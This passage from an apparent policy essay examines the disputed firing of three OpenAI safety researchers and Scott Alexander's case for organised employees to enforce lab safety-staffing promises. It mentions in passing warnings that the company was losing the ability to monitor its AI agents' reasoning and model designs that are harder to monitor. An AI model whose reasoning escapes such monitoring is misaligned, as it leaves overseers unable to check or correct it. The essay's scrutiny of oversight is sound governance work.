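The researchers give a different account. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

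Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that, according to the letter, she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. The three researchers also denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor, and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

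We can't tell from this who is right. The researchers have given more specifics, but they have an obvious interest in the outcome and may not know everything the investigation found. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for saying little, but its statement would read much the same if its reasons were bad. Wang's account confirms an incident with an executive's email, but it doesn't settle whether the incident justified firing her, and it has no bearing on the other two.

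An employee who hears that someone lost a job over contact with METR, and can't find out what that person did wrong, has good reason to say less to the next auditor, even if OpenAI is in the right. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz calls such rules "a key early test". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but the restrictions on its November assessors suggest that many of these conversations will, for now, go through the company.

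SB 53 might not have helped the three even if they are right about OpenAI's motives, because it doesn't protect disclosures to METR. For a staffing audit, the simplest remedy would be for the lab to promise in writing, at almost no expense, that employees may answer the auditor's questions about their own work and that it won't ask who said what.

### Organised employees

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks employees should organise, though not necessarily in a formal union, to protect themselves and monitor whether their employers keep their promises. US labour law protects "concerted activity" by two or more workers over their working conditions, and he points out that the size of the safety team is a workplace issue as well as a safety issue. A company couldn't legally fire people just for belonging to such a group, planning demands with other members, or striking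 over working conditions, although it could hire replacements during a strike.

He suggests that these groups could press for disclosures like those in Dean and Larsen's plan, and set deadlines for bringing in evaluators with real access. His best argument is that companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them. A group of employees that would investigate and complain about a broken promise could therefore help an honest executive, who would otherwise have no way to prove good faith. The staff would also notice a change much sooner than an outsider, as the Superalignment team did.

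Organised staff could also help with competitive pressure between labs. If OpenAI said it couldn't afford 20% safety staff unless Anthropic did the same, employees at both companies could ask for the same minimum. Astral Codex Ten notes that talks between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than talks between companies. It also notes that demands are on firmer legal ground when they have a plausible link to working conditions, and staffing demands do have one.

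Alexander relies more on bargaining power than on the law, because a lab can't easily replace a dozen top researchers. Curi (2026) provides some evidence for this in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reporting that OpenAI's president dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Curi also reports that employees say they helped move the company towards accepting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson, however, attributed the company's policy positions mainly to what it sees in its own technology.

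The October dismissals are evidence on the other side, because OpenAI let Balesni and Korbak go even though they had led a very influential paper on monitoring what models think. Alexander believes an organisation would have made the company more careful. He may be right, though he also writes that the accusations against the three now seem to be false, which goes further than the public evidence supports.

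His case has other weak points. Labour law doesn't protect supervisors and managers in the same way, so the people who run safety teams, and know most about their staffing, might have to stay out. A group dominated by safety researchers would benefit from a high minimum and might be generous about who counts as safety staff. Capabilities researchers, who outnumber them, may see little reason to strike for a rule that moves their colleagues and chips to other work. Many employees also hold company shares, which would lose value if a public quarrel over a broken promise scared off investors.

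The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is helping interested employees and looking into ways to do more. It would have an advantage over an annual audit because its members are at work every day. If it published a yearly survey of how its members spend their time, outsiders would get some of the information the 40 interviews would provide, without needing the lab's permission. But the respondents would be volunteers, so nobody could calculate a reliable margin of error.
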